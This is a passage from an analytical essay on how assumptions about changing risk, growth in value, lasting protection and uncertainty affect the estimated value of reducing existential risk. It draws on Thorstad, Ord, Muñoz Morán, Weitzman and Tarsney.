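| 0.00016% to 0.008% | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 62,500 to 3.1 million | 31 to 1,600 | 3,100 to 156,000 |

(In the top row, Thorstad prints 5.00 where the original method gives 0.50, and 13 where his own formula gives 25. With the total risk at 1%, the biological risk in that row can't exceed 1% either.)

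Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. In the original column, biosecurity costs less than that on two of the three methods and on part of the range of the third. If the total risk is 20% and the cut lasts for one century, biosecurity doesn't cost less on any of the methods. The ranking of the two causes reverses even though the programme costs the same and removes the same amount of biological risk.

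But adding background risk does not always reverse the result. With a total risk of 1% and a permanent cut in risk, the costs are almost the same as in the original. The expected future shrinks from 10,000 centuries to about 100, but the programme now helps in each of them, and 100 × 100 is 10,000. The reversal therefore comes from assuming that risk stays at 20%, that the programme's effect ends with this century, or both. Thorstad defends the shorter effect by arguing that people today have little influence over risk in distant centuries, which is hard to dispute for most programmes.

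The assumption of a permanent 20% risk is more doubtful. In the same forum comments, Ord called it more contentious than assuming that humanity will last as long as a typical species, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did. He added that a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would be enough to make their estimate of a million years too low. The arithmetic is right, since 500 million years divided by 400 is 1.25 million. Another commenter asked why permanently high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and called this the main point of disagreement.

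Ord also objected to the word "mistakes", because Thorstad had replaced some assumptions about the future with others and had found no error in the moral reasoning. He agreed that persistently high risk lowers the value of reducing risk now, and noted that he had said so in *The Precipice*. He thought a better criticism would be that much of the estimated value of reducing risk comes from a small chance of an extremely long future. Even if the estimates are correct as averages, it may be unwise to base decisions on them.

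### Population, and a recent reply

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the assumed size of future populations. Bostrom and others assume that the Earth, or the galaxy, will hold as many people as it can support, whereas demographers estimate how many people are likely to be born. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears of only 20 to 30 billion future births if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman.

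Thorstad also tests a more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which compares spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk with spending the same sum on global health. Tarsney assumes that humanity will start settling the stars within a thousand years, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk then does more good if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad instead assumes that settlers spend a thousand years developing each new planet before anyone moves on, which slows the expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to about 0.145%. A low enough later risk still favours spending on extinction risk, but it must now be about nine times lower. On population, Ord replied that permanent decline belongs among the scenarios but would not change the expected value much.

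The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar reply to the whole paper in December 2025, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring extinction risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Preventing a catastrophe now is then worth a hundredth of what the simplest argument implies. Because he starts from an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 people, his argument still holds after this reduction and many more like it.

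This works against anyone who treats the constant-risk model as certain, but Thorstad doesn't. In the comments on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he agrees that even a one-in-a-million chance of a large and permanent fall in risk would, on many assumptions, restore astronomical value. He replies that such a chance needs an argument behind it, and that several other doubts, each lowering the value by a few orders of magnitude, might together lower it enough. One commenter on the Bulldog's post made a related point. The original case needed only a dangerous technology and a large future population, but the repaired case also needs some way of bringing all other risks close to zero and keeping them there. Readers who doubt that this is possible have much less reason to accept the repaired case.

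## Which results survive when risk changes, value grows or protection lasts?

The constant-risk model assumes that risk never changes, that every century is worth the same and that a safety programme protects only the present century. Each assumption is doubtful, and different results depend on different assumptions.

### A bound for any later path of risk

Holmes's formula from the previous section, which allows for any later path of risk and value, is easier to use in another form. Let r₁ be this century's risk, and let U be the value of the future, including this century, if humanity survives the century. Since V = (1 − r₁)U, cutting r₁ by a fraction f gives

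gain = f × r₁ × U.

In this identity, everything we don't know about later centuries is in U.

We can bound U without forecasting those centuries one by one. Suppose for now that each century is worth v. Raising the risk in any later century can only lower U. So if later risk always stays between r_min and r_max, U is smallest when risk is always r_max and largest when it is always r_min. A constant risk r makes U equal to v/r, which gives

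f·r₁·v/r_max ≤ gain ≤ f·r₁·v/r_min.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and the risk in each later century is between 1% and 10%. The programme is worth between 0.2v and 2v, and these bounds hold whatever the order of high-risk and low-risk centuries.

The constant-risk model values the same programme at fv, or 0.1v. This is a lower bound for anyone sure that risk will never rise above today's level, and an upper bound for anyone sure that it will never fall below that level. Thorstad's cap of v on the value of any such programme therefore holds if no later century is less dangerous than this one and value doesn't grow.

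The model can underestimate the programme's value by much more than it can overestimate it. Even if extinction were certain next century, surviving this one would still be worth v, and the programme would be worth f·r₁·v, or 0.02v. So with risk at 20%, the constant-risk figure is at most five times too high. It can be too low by any factor, because r_min can be arbitrarily small, so how low risk could eventually go matters most.

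### The time of perils

According to the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. *High risk, low reward* models the hypothesis with a risk of r in each of N perilous centuries, including this one, and a lower risk r_l in every later century.

U then has two parts. The perilous centuries contribute v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r. The safe future is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l, and a civilisation that gets through this century has a chance of (1 − r)^(N−1) of reaching it. Multiplying both parts by f·r gives

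gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_safe.

If risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, a programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 82v, compared with 0.1v in the constant-risk model. The first term is 0.1v × (1 − 0.8^5), or about 0.07v. The second is f·r (0.02) times the chance of surviving the other four perilous centuries (0.8^4, or about 0.41) times V_safe (9,999v), or about 81.9v.

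The table gives Thorstad's results for the same programme, with a risk of 20% in each perilous century.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Reducing existential risk has a large value only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. If there are 50 perilous centuries and humanity survives the first, it has only about one chance in 56,000 of surviving the rest, so the safe future adds little value. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might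 do better to enjoy the time she has.

The hypothesis also changes how pessimism affects the value of a relative cut. The product r(1 − r)^(N−1) rises with r until r reaches 1/N, then falls. With five perilous centuries and a risk of 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 18v if the risk in each perilous century is 2%, 82v if it is 20%, and 31v if it is 50%. So pessimism about the next few centuries can considerably strengthen the case for safety work, as long as it isn't too extreme and doesn't extend to later centuries.

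Higher perilous risk still lowers the value of cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points, but much less than in the constant-risk model. Raising perilous risk from 2% to 20% divides that value by a little over two in this example, compared with ten under constant risk.

### Is there good reason to expect risk to fall?

The 82v figure rests on the demanding assumption that risk later falls to 0.01% per century. Ord puts natural risk alone at the same level over the next century, and total risk at one in six. To reach 0.01%, humanity would have to remove almost all the risk it creates, or make natural hazards less deadly as well.

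Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect this. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become more destructive, and by the same reasoning more advanced technology should make it higher still. He examines several arguments that something will intervene. (One of them, that richer societies will choose to buy more safety, needs an economic model.)

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and he tests the idea on particular virtues. If humanity became more united, governments would care about everyone's safety, not only their own citizens'. But India and China each hold more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. Even for a country with 5% of the world's population, the multiple would be twenty, whereas risk would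 have to fall 2,000-fold to go from 20% to 0.01%. Greater patience would help too, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

The comparison between twenty and 2,000 is weaker than it looks because it assumes that safety improves roughly in proportion to how much governments care about it, which might not be true. For example, two countries that agree to end an arms race can remove a danger without either caring more about the other's citizens. But someone would still need to explain why such agreements would cover nearly every danger and last.

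Space settlement has a similar problem. A second planet would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a small part of the risk that pessimists worry about. Thorstad doubts that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to send it to Mars. Settlements several light years apart might have years of warning, but humanity won't have such settlements for many millennia. A Mars colony would probably protect better against accidents, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, because nobody would be trying to send it to Mars.

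In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage every other danger. This is a large omission because many of the pessimists he is answering think AI is both a leading source of risk and the most likely way out of it. His conclusion therefore applies only to the arguments that don't rely on AI, which he finds inconclusive.

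Critics reply that inconclusive arguments are enough. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that an expected value should average over every model that someone finds credible. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes then makes the expected stakes high. Some supporters of work on the long-term future value it at no more than ten times the best near-term spending, and others at 10,000 times or more. Yetter-Chappell wonders how much of this gap arises because some people report the value from their best-guess model and others report an average across models.

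Thorstad's 2022 paper, *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, is open to this objection. It called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing risk, but a hypothesis that is probably false can still have a 1% chance of being true.

Thorstad answered in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The version of the time of perils that produces enormous values combines several claims: risk is now 10–20% a century, it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15. He argues that countless other stories about the future are equally specific, and that most must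 have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. In the comments, Yetter-Chappell replied that the carol scenario is far less credible than the time of perils, and that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works.

Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad is right that the probability needs an argument. But a figure like 10^−15 looks far too low. Humanity's survival record makes it very unlikely that natural risk averaged more than about 0.7% a century over the past 200,000 years, so low risk would be a return to past conditions. The record doesn't establish that risk would stay at 0.01%.

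If the five-century version above has a 1% chance of being true, and risk otherwise stays at 20% for ever, the programme is worth about 0.9v, which is nine times the constant-risk figure but still less than the value of one century. Its value would be astronomical only if later risk were much lower, the probability were higher or the future grew in value.

### When later centuries are worth more

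Future centuries may have more people in them, or people with better lives. Thorstad returns to constant risk and supposes that the i-th century is worth i times v (linear growth), i² times v (quadratic) or i³ times v (cubic). In the identity, growth changes only U. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

- fv/r with linear growth
- fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth
- fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ with cubic growth.

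Linear growth adds the extra r because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long has ten times as many centuries, each worth about ten times as much on average. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in risk.

| | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
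| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

The first row gives the surprising result of the constant-risk model, that the level of risk doesn't affect the value of a relative cut. This result fails under any of these kinds of growth. A person who believes that risk is 20% a century must then value the cut less than a person who believes it is 0.2%, by a factor of 100 with linear growth, about 11,000 with quadratic and 1.2 million with cubic. Thorstad's broader conclusion gets stronger, because the faster value grows, the more believing that risk will stay high reduces the relative value of the cut. Growth by itself also adds little for the pessimist, for whom the cut is worth less than five centuries of value even with quadratic growth.

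The cubic figures assume that expansion starts immediately. If value stays at v for a thousand years and only then starts to grow cubically, the 60.5v at a risk of 20% shrinks to about 6.6v, because humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting that long. At a risk of 0.02%, the same delay barely reduces the figure. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth will happen, since demographers expect the population to shrink and even a spacefaring society might not want to settle in every direction at once.

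Growth in value makes the two-sided bound much looser. With linear growth, its terms v/r_max and v/r_min become v/r_max² and v/r_min². In the earlier example, where later risk stayed between 1% and 10%, the range of 0.2v to 2v becomes 2v to 200v. With quadratic growth, it runs from 38v to nearly 40,000v. The upper end is then about 1,000 times the lower end, compared with 10 times when every century has the same value, so the same uncertainty about later risk now leaves the answer almost completely open.

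A time of perils combined with growth has far more effect than either alone. With linear growth, the value in the five-century example rises from 82v to about 820,000v, so a 1% chance of that scenario would be worth 8,200v. Yetter-Chappell's argument is much stronger in this case. But someone who relies on it needs to defend both the fall in risk and the growth, including the assumption that the ten-thousandth century would be worth ten thousand times as much as this one.

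Exponential growth can make the value of cutting risk infinite, if growth is fast enough to outweigh the chance of extinction each century. This is Sittler's threshold from the first section. Just below it, with growth and risk both at 20% a century, a 10% cut in risk is worth only 0.6v. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. Being a million times richer doesn't make anyone a million times better off, and at 2.1% growth a year, income per person would rise from $12,000 to more than $10^100 within 110 centuries.

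### When protection lasts

Suppose instead that a programme cuts risk by the same fraction in every century, for ever, while risk starts out constant and each century is worth v. The value of the future rises from v(1/r − 1) to v(1/((1 − f)r) − 1), so the gain is

fv/((1 − f)r).

This is the general form of the lasting cut in the first section. At a risk of 20%, cutting risk by a tenth for ever is worth only five-ninths of v, and cutting it by 90% for ever is worth 45v. The gain is no longer capped and grows without limit as f approaches 1. But Thorstad argues that a pessimist would need nearly complete and permanent safety to reach astronomical value this way, and he knows of no proposal that would provide it. Removing all risk for a limited time isn't enough either. Ten centuries of perfect safety add exactly ten centuries of value, because humanity then faces the same prospects as before.

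Most real programmes last for some time between one century and for ever. For a small cut that lasts P centuries, we can apply the identity to each protected century in turn. Protecting a century is worth fv if humanity reaches it, and the chance of reaching the k-th century is (1 − r)^(k−1). Adding these up gives approximately

gain = fv × [1 − (1 − r)^P]/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, one century of protection is worth fv, five centuries are worth 3.4fv, and permanent protection is worth 5fv. Each extra century adds less than the one before because humanity is less likely to be there to benefit. At a risk of 0.1%, permanent protection is worth 1,000fv, so how long a programme lasts matters far more to someone who thinks risk is low.

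### Twenty combinations

The assumptions can also fail together. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023), Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combines four paths of risk with five paths of value. Risk stays constant, falls after one perilous period (which he calls a "great filter"), falls but rises again in a second one, or declines exponentially. Value stays constant, grows linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follows a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a cap.

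He works in years so that the model can handle programmes that last less than a century. His unit of value is one year of the world as it was in 2023, with about eight billion people. He considers a programme that cuts extinction risk by 0.01% of its level, with protection lasting 1, 5, 50, 500 or 2,000 years. These are his results for five years of protection, in years of value.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
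| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The same programme's smallest value is a little over four hours of the present world, and its largest is about 110 million times greater. Almost all of this range comes from combining growth with a fall in risk. A time of perils makes the programme only about 18 times more valuable if value stays constant, but 160,000 times more valuable if value grows cubically.

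Even the ranking of the growth paths depends on risk. When risk is constant, safety work is worth over 500 times as much under logistic growth as under cubic growth, but in a time of perils it is worth less than a sixth as much. Logistic growth happens mostly early, while humanity is still likely to be alive, and then levels off. Cubic growth starts slowly but continues indefinitely, so most of its value depends on humanity surviving for a long time. We therefore can't tell which path makes safety work more valuable just from which one eventually reaches a higher value.

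If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving a second great filter, that filter lowers the value by only about a fifth, whichever path value follows, because whatever lies beyond it is kept with 80% probability. Thorstad's demand that risk stay low "with no exceptions" is therefore stricter than necessary if the exceptions are rare. Ten such filters, however, would leave only about a tenth of the value.

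Risk falls less in Muñoz Morán's worked "time of perils" example than the name suggests. He sets it at about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% over the whole century, and at 0.01% a year after that. With these inputs, the identity values one year of protection at 0.0018 years, within about 2% of his computed result. But 0.01% a year is about 1% a century, a hundred times the lowest risk in Thorstad's table. It is also higher than even the loosest bound on natural risk from humanity's survival record, 1 in 14,000 a year. At 0.01% a year, humanity would have less than one chance in 10^43 of lasting another million years. If the future is safer than this, the values in the time-of-perils rows are too low.

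Protection has diminishing returns. With constant risk and value, one year of protection is worth 0.0001 years, 50 years are worth 0.0047, 500 are worth 0.030 and 2,000 are worth 0.044. The simple formula gives the same numbers and a limit of 0.045 for permanent protection, so the richer model adds nothing in this case.

In a time of perils, protection is valuable mainly while the danger lasts. Each year of protection adds about 0.0018 years of value during the perilous century and about 0.00008 afterwards. But with 2,000 years of protection and constant value, the programme is worth more with two filters than with one (0.38 against 0.31), presumably because it is still working when the second arrives.

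Muñoz Morán suspects that few programmes reduce risk for more than 50 years. A law might last only until the next election, and new technology can make an old safeguard irrelevant. Even a lasting safeguard may deserve little credit for its later years if someone else would have built one anyway. A shield against asteroids might be an exception, since it could work for thousands of years. He offers the 50-year figure as a hypothesis and gives no data for it. In the formulas, going from one year of protection to 50 multiplies the value by 47 to 50 in every scenario.

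### When the value is finite

In an infinitely long future, the expected value might be infinite, and comparing programmes would then be difficult. Muñoz Morán proves that this doesn't happen if risk settles at any level above zero and value follows one of his five paths. Each year's contribution to the total is the chance of surviving to that year multiplied by the year's value. From one year to the next, this contribution changes by the factor

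(1 − r_t+1) × v_t+1/v_t.

With polynomial or logistic growth, the ratio v_{t+1}/v_t approaches 1. Cubic growth, for example, adds only about 0.3% in the thousandth period. The survival factor stays below 1 by a fixed amount, so each contribution is eventually smaller than the one before by at least a fixed proportion, which makes the sum finite. The value of a programme is the difference between two such sums, so it is also finite.

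His summary of the result, that value is finite if risk doesn't tend to zero, is slightly too strong. Suppose risk is 20% in centuries 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero in between. Risk then doesn't tend to zero, but each safe stretch is about ten times as long as the last and only 20% less likely to be reached, so the expected duration is infinite. The proof holds only if risk approaches a positive level, or at least stays above some positive floor.

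If risk does tend to zero, the total value can be finite or infinite. A hazard of 2/(1 + t) per century, with t in centuries, gives an expected duration of one century, but if value grows in proportion to 1 + t, the same hazard gives an infinite total. The other exception Muñoz Morán notes is exponential growth without a cap, because the ratio v_{t+1}/v_t then stays above 1.

A simulation that stops after a finite time can easily miss an infinite expected value. Suppose risk starts at 0.22% a year and falls by 0.01% of its level each year. The annual risks then sum to about 22, and humanity has roughly one chance in five billion of lasting for ever. That chance makes the expected duration infinite, but it would add almost nothing to a total over the first 100,000 years, where Muñoz Morán stopped his calculation for exponential decline. He warns that the results for that path can mislead.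 The bottom row of his table is best read as the value of the first 100,000 years.

The table below shows what happens to the constant-risk model's results when its assumptions change. "Relative cut" means a cut in this century's risk alone, unless otherwise noted.

| Result in the constant-risk model | What happens to it | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gain is f·r₁ times the value of the future given survival | Holds | The programme affects only this century's risk |
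| A relative cut is worth at most v | Holds if no later century is safer than this one and value doesn't grow; can reverse otherwise | A short time of perils with a very low later risk breaks it by a wide margin |
| The level of risk doesn't affect the value of a relative cut | Fails | With growth, higher permanent risk lowers the value; in a time of perils, higher risk raises it up to about 1/N |
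| Higher risk lowers the value of a fixed percentage-point cut | Holds with growth, weakens in a short time of perils | The effect depends on how much danger remains after this century |
| A lasting cut is worth more than a temporary one | Holds | Each extra year usually adds less, but can add more if a new dangerous period begins |
| The future has finite value | Holds with polynomial or capped growth; can reverse otherwise | Risk must stay above a positive floor |

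## What changes when the level of risk is itself uncertain?

Nobody knows how high existential risk is now or will be later. Averaging the levels that seem possible and putting the average into the constant-risk model gives only a lower bound on the expected future, and the actual expectation can be much higher.

Suppose risk never changes, and we think it equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century. The average is 10.05%, and with r = 10.05%, the expected future, (1 − r)/r, is about 9 centuries. But the expected future is 4 centuries if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%, which average to about 500.

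The gap arises because expected duration is a convex function of risk, so its graph curves upwards. Lowering the rate from its average to 0.1% adds 990 centuries, while raising it to 20% removes only 5. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it, so the average of the durations exceeds the duration at the average rate unless we are certain of the rate.

The average rate puts no upper bound on how long humanity can expect to last. If we lowered the 0.1% towards zero and raised the 20% slightly to keep the average at 10.05%, the expected future would grow without limit. So two people can agree on the average risk and still disagree enormously about the expected length of humanity's future.

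### Why the effective rate falls

The average rate is right for the coming century but wrong for later centuries, because surviving is evidence about which rate is the true one. The table uses the same example. Its last column shows the effective rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in the next century, given survival until then and allowing for our uncertainty.

| Centuries survived | Chance of lasting that long | Same chance at a known 10.05% | Effective rate for the next century |
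| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10.05% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 66% | 59% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 55% | 35% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 50% | 12% | 0.33% |
| 50 | 48% | 0.5% | 0.10% |

The true risk in this example stays constant. If it were 20% per century, humanity would almost certainly have died out by the fiftieth century, so anyone still alive then should conclude that the risk was 0.1% all along.

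Sozou (1998) used this effect in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* to explain why people in experiments value delayed rewards as if the hazard fell with time. Ord (2023) connects it in *The Lindy Effect* with the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last much longer. He shows that this tendency can appear even when the hazard is rising, provided we are uncertain how large it is.

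The best-known version comes from economics. Economists often discount future benefits at a yearly rate r, so that a dollar in t years counts as e^(−rt) dollars today. This is the survival formula with an interest rate in place of the hazard rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, pointed out that someone unsure of the rate should average the discount factors e^(−rt), and should not average the rates themselves. If rate r_j has probability p_j, the effective rate at time t is a weighted average of the possible rates, and the weight on r_j is proportional to

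p_j × e^(−r_j t).

The weight on any higher rate r_j, relative to the weight on the lowest rate r_min, shrinks in proportion to e^(−(r_j − r_min)t), so almost all the weight eventually falls on r_min. Weitzman also shows that when each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under these weights, so it falls faster when we are more uncertain.

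For interest rates, economists disputed whether this was the right thing to average, because another method that seemed equally reasonable gave the opposite result. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle by modelling people who plan their consumption optimally, and again found that the long-run rate declines towards its lowest possible value. *Should we discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate?* also found the original claim qualitatively correct in a model with risk-averse people. The dispute does not affect survival, because by the rules of probability, the chance that humanity is alive in a given century is the average of its chances under each possible risk rate.

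However, this result concerns the distant future, and a low rate may be too improbable to matter much. If we give 0.1% risk a probability of only 1%, and 20% risk the other 99%, it takes about 21 centuries of survival before the two are equally credible. The expected future is 14 centuries, compared with 4 at the average rate. If the low rate has a probability of one in a million, it takes 62 centuries, and the possibility of low risk adds only about five weeks to the expected future. The effective rate still eventually falls to 0.1%, but humanity is very unlikely to survive that long.

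### An infinite average

Uncertainty can even make the expected future infinite. Suppose that every risk between 0% and 100% per century is equally likely. The chance of lasting at least n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), and the expected number of centuries is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which has no finite total. The average rate is 50%, at which humanity could expect one century.

Every rate above zero gives a finite expected future, so the infinity comes entirely from averaging over rates that are arbitrarily close to zero. The previous section's condition for finite value therefore becomes stricter. Risk has to stay above the same positive floor in every scenario we consider, rather than above a different floor in each. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* has a similar result for climate change, where a vanishingly small probability of discount rates near zero makes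 the expected damage approach infinity.

In this example, though, the infinity matters little in practice. If humanity cannot last more than a billion years (ten million centuries), the sum is about 16 centuries.

### When uncertainty changes the value of safety

A longer expected future doesn't automatically make reducing risk more valuable. In the earlier example of even odds on 20% and 0.1%, the expected future is over 50 times longer than the average rate implies. But if this century's risk is always the same as later risk, a programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv at either rate, and so is worth fv on average.

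Now suppose we know this century's risk is 20% and are uncertain only about later centuries. By the identity from the previous section, the programme is worth f × 0.2 × U, where U is the value of the future if humanity survives this century. U is 5v if later risk is 20% and 1,000v if it is 0.1%, so it averages about 500v and the programme is worth about 100fv. Using the average later risk of 10.05% would give only about 2fv.

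A programme's expected value depends on whether the futures with a lot of risk to remove now are also the ones with a lot to save later. In the first case they never are, because a high risk now also means a short future. An analyst who multiplied f by the average risk this century (10.05%) and the average value of U (about 500v) would get about 50fv, which is about 50 times too high. So averaging two connected quantities separately can also overvalue a programme.

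The first case changes if we measure the cut in percentage points or if later centuries are worth more. Removing a twentieth of a percentage point is worth about 0.25v on average, compared with 0.005v if we use the average rate. With linear growth, a relative cut is worth fv/r, which averages about 500fv, compared with 10fv if we use the average rate. Uncertainty therefore makes no difference only if the cut is relative, every century has the same value and the risk stays the same over time.

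### Tarsney's two models

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) uses this kind of reasoning to test a common objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. The objection is that nobody can predict such effects. Tarsney makes the comparison described earlier, between spending $1 million on global health and spending it on reducing existential risk over the next thousand years. He expects the health grant to provide the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life.

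He deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to the second grant. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so the grant raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low.

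The grant's benefits then last until something cancels them, which happens at a constant rate r per year. They could be cancelled by a later extinction, or by the arrival or evolution of another civilisation that would have filled the gap if humanity had died out. Tarsney thinks such replacements happen at most once in a million years on average, so if r is well above one in a million per year, it is almost entirely extinction risk.

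In his steady-state model, humanity never settles other stars, and life on Earth continues to produce six billion healthy years annually. Multiplying this by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 healthy years for each year that civilisation lasts. The total matches the health grant's 10,000 only if civilisation lasts about 83 million years on average, which requires r to be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year.

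In the cubic-growth model, the one Thorstad adjusted, settlers spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people at an average star. The number of stars reached after t years grows with t³. Adding up t³ × e^(−rt) over all time gives 6/r⁴, so dividing r by ten makes the grant about 10,000 times more valuable. The increase is smaller once the settlers run out of stars in the Milky Way. The break-even rate is 0.000135 a year, equivalent to the 1.34% a century that Thorstad started from.

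The table gives the value of the existential-risk grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

| Rate r per year | Steady state | Cubic growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

Because of the fourth power, the cubic break-even rate changes little when the grant's effectiveness changes. A grant 16 times as effective would only double the rate. An earlier version of the paper (Tarsney 2020) used a less effective alternative grant, worth 3,000 healthy years, and the break-even rate was 0.000182. Making the alternative more than three times better lowered that rate by only a quarter. In the steady-state model, the same change lowered the break-even rate by 70%, from 4 to 1.2 in 100 million. That model is also much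 more sensitive to the other assumptions. If the grant reduced risk by one in ten billion and the solar system produced 100 times as much value as today, the grant would be the better choice at any rate below 0.6% a year.

Tarsney thinks the true rate could plausibly be on either side of the cubic threshold, and that the steady-state threshold is extremely demanding. But he argues that comparing thresholds with a best guess wrongly ignores the convexity. Suppose the cubic model is right, and r is one in a million with a probability of 0.1% and one in a thousand otherwise. The average rate is almost exactly one in a thousand. At that rate, the grant is worth 0.00034 times as much as the health grant, but its expected value across both possible rates is about 47,000 times that of the health grant. Uncertainty has such a large effect because the grant cuts near-term risk by a fixed amount, and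 only the later rate is uncertain.

A full calculation would need a probability for every possible rate, and the answer would depend heavily on guesses about the lowest rates. Tarsney instead does a bounding exercise, using minimum probabilities. He argues that anything below one in a thousand would be overconfident, both for the chance of space settlement and for the chance that r is at most one in a million if settlement happens. Multiplying these minimums gives at least a one in a million chance of a future in which the grant is worth 47 million times the health grant. The grant is therefore worth at least 47 times the health grant, even if r is one in a thousand in every other case.

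He adds two more minimums: a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster, and a one-in-a-million chance that they use the energy of whole stars to run vast numbers of simulated minds with good lives. With all four minimums, the lower bound rises to 160 billion times the health grant. This bound holds only if the futures without simulated minds are not bad on average, since a large enough negative value would cancel the gain.

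The same method has much less effect in the steady-state model. Tarsney assumes that an Earthbound civilisation ends within 500 million years, so even at a rate of zero the grant is worth only six times the health grant. We would need to give rates near zero a probability of at least one in six for the grant to match the health grant.

So the case for the grant depends on combining low risk with growth, and the grant is very unlikely to make any difference. Tarsney says most of its advantage could depend on assumptions whose joint probability, including the chance that the grant makes a difference at all, is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic estimates, it might be 10⁻⁸ or more. He concludes that the case is robust for someone willing to maximise expected value at any odds, but that these odds are a good reason to hesitate. The expected value also comes mostly from a less distant future than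 longtermists often have in mind. If r is 1 in 100,000, 99% of it comes within about a million years.

### How likely is a very long future?

All of this depends on how much probability very low rates of risk deserve. Beckstead (2013) puts the probability that humanity lasts a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, between 1% and 99%. Much depends on decisions that people have not yet made. He means reasonable betting odds, and he counts any intelligent descendants as humanity, since few species last even ten million years. He then gives survivors a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting for 100 trillion years, which makes the expected future at least 10 billion years long.

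Sittler replies that we can't tell whether 1% is cautious or daring until we say what might cause extinction. If there are only a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, then surviving another thousand centuries would be strong evidence that humanity had dealt with them, and risk should fall. But new technologies might keep creating new dangers. Even if these added a risk of only one in a million per century, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving all ten million centuries in a billion years. Sittler thinks a very low probability no longer looks overconfident when humanity has to survive every one of so many centuries.

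Humanity might one day run out of important technologies to invent, which would empty the urn. But if 500 technologies each carried an independent 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be only about 0.7%.

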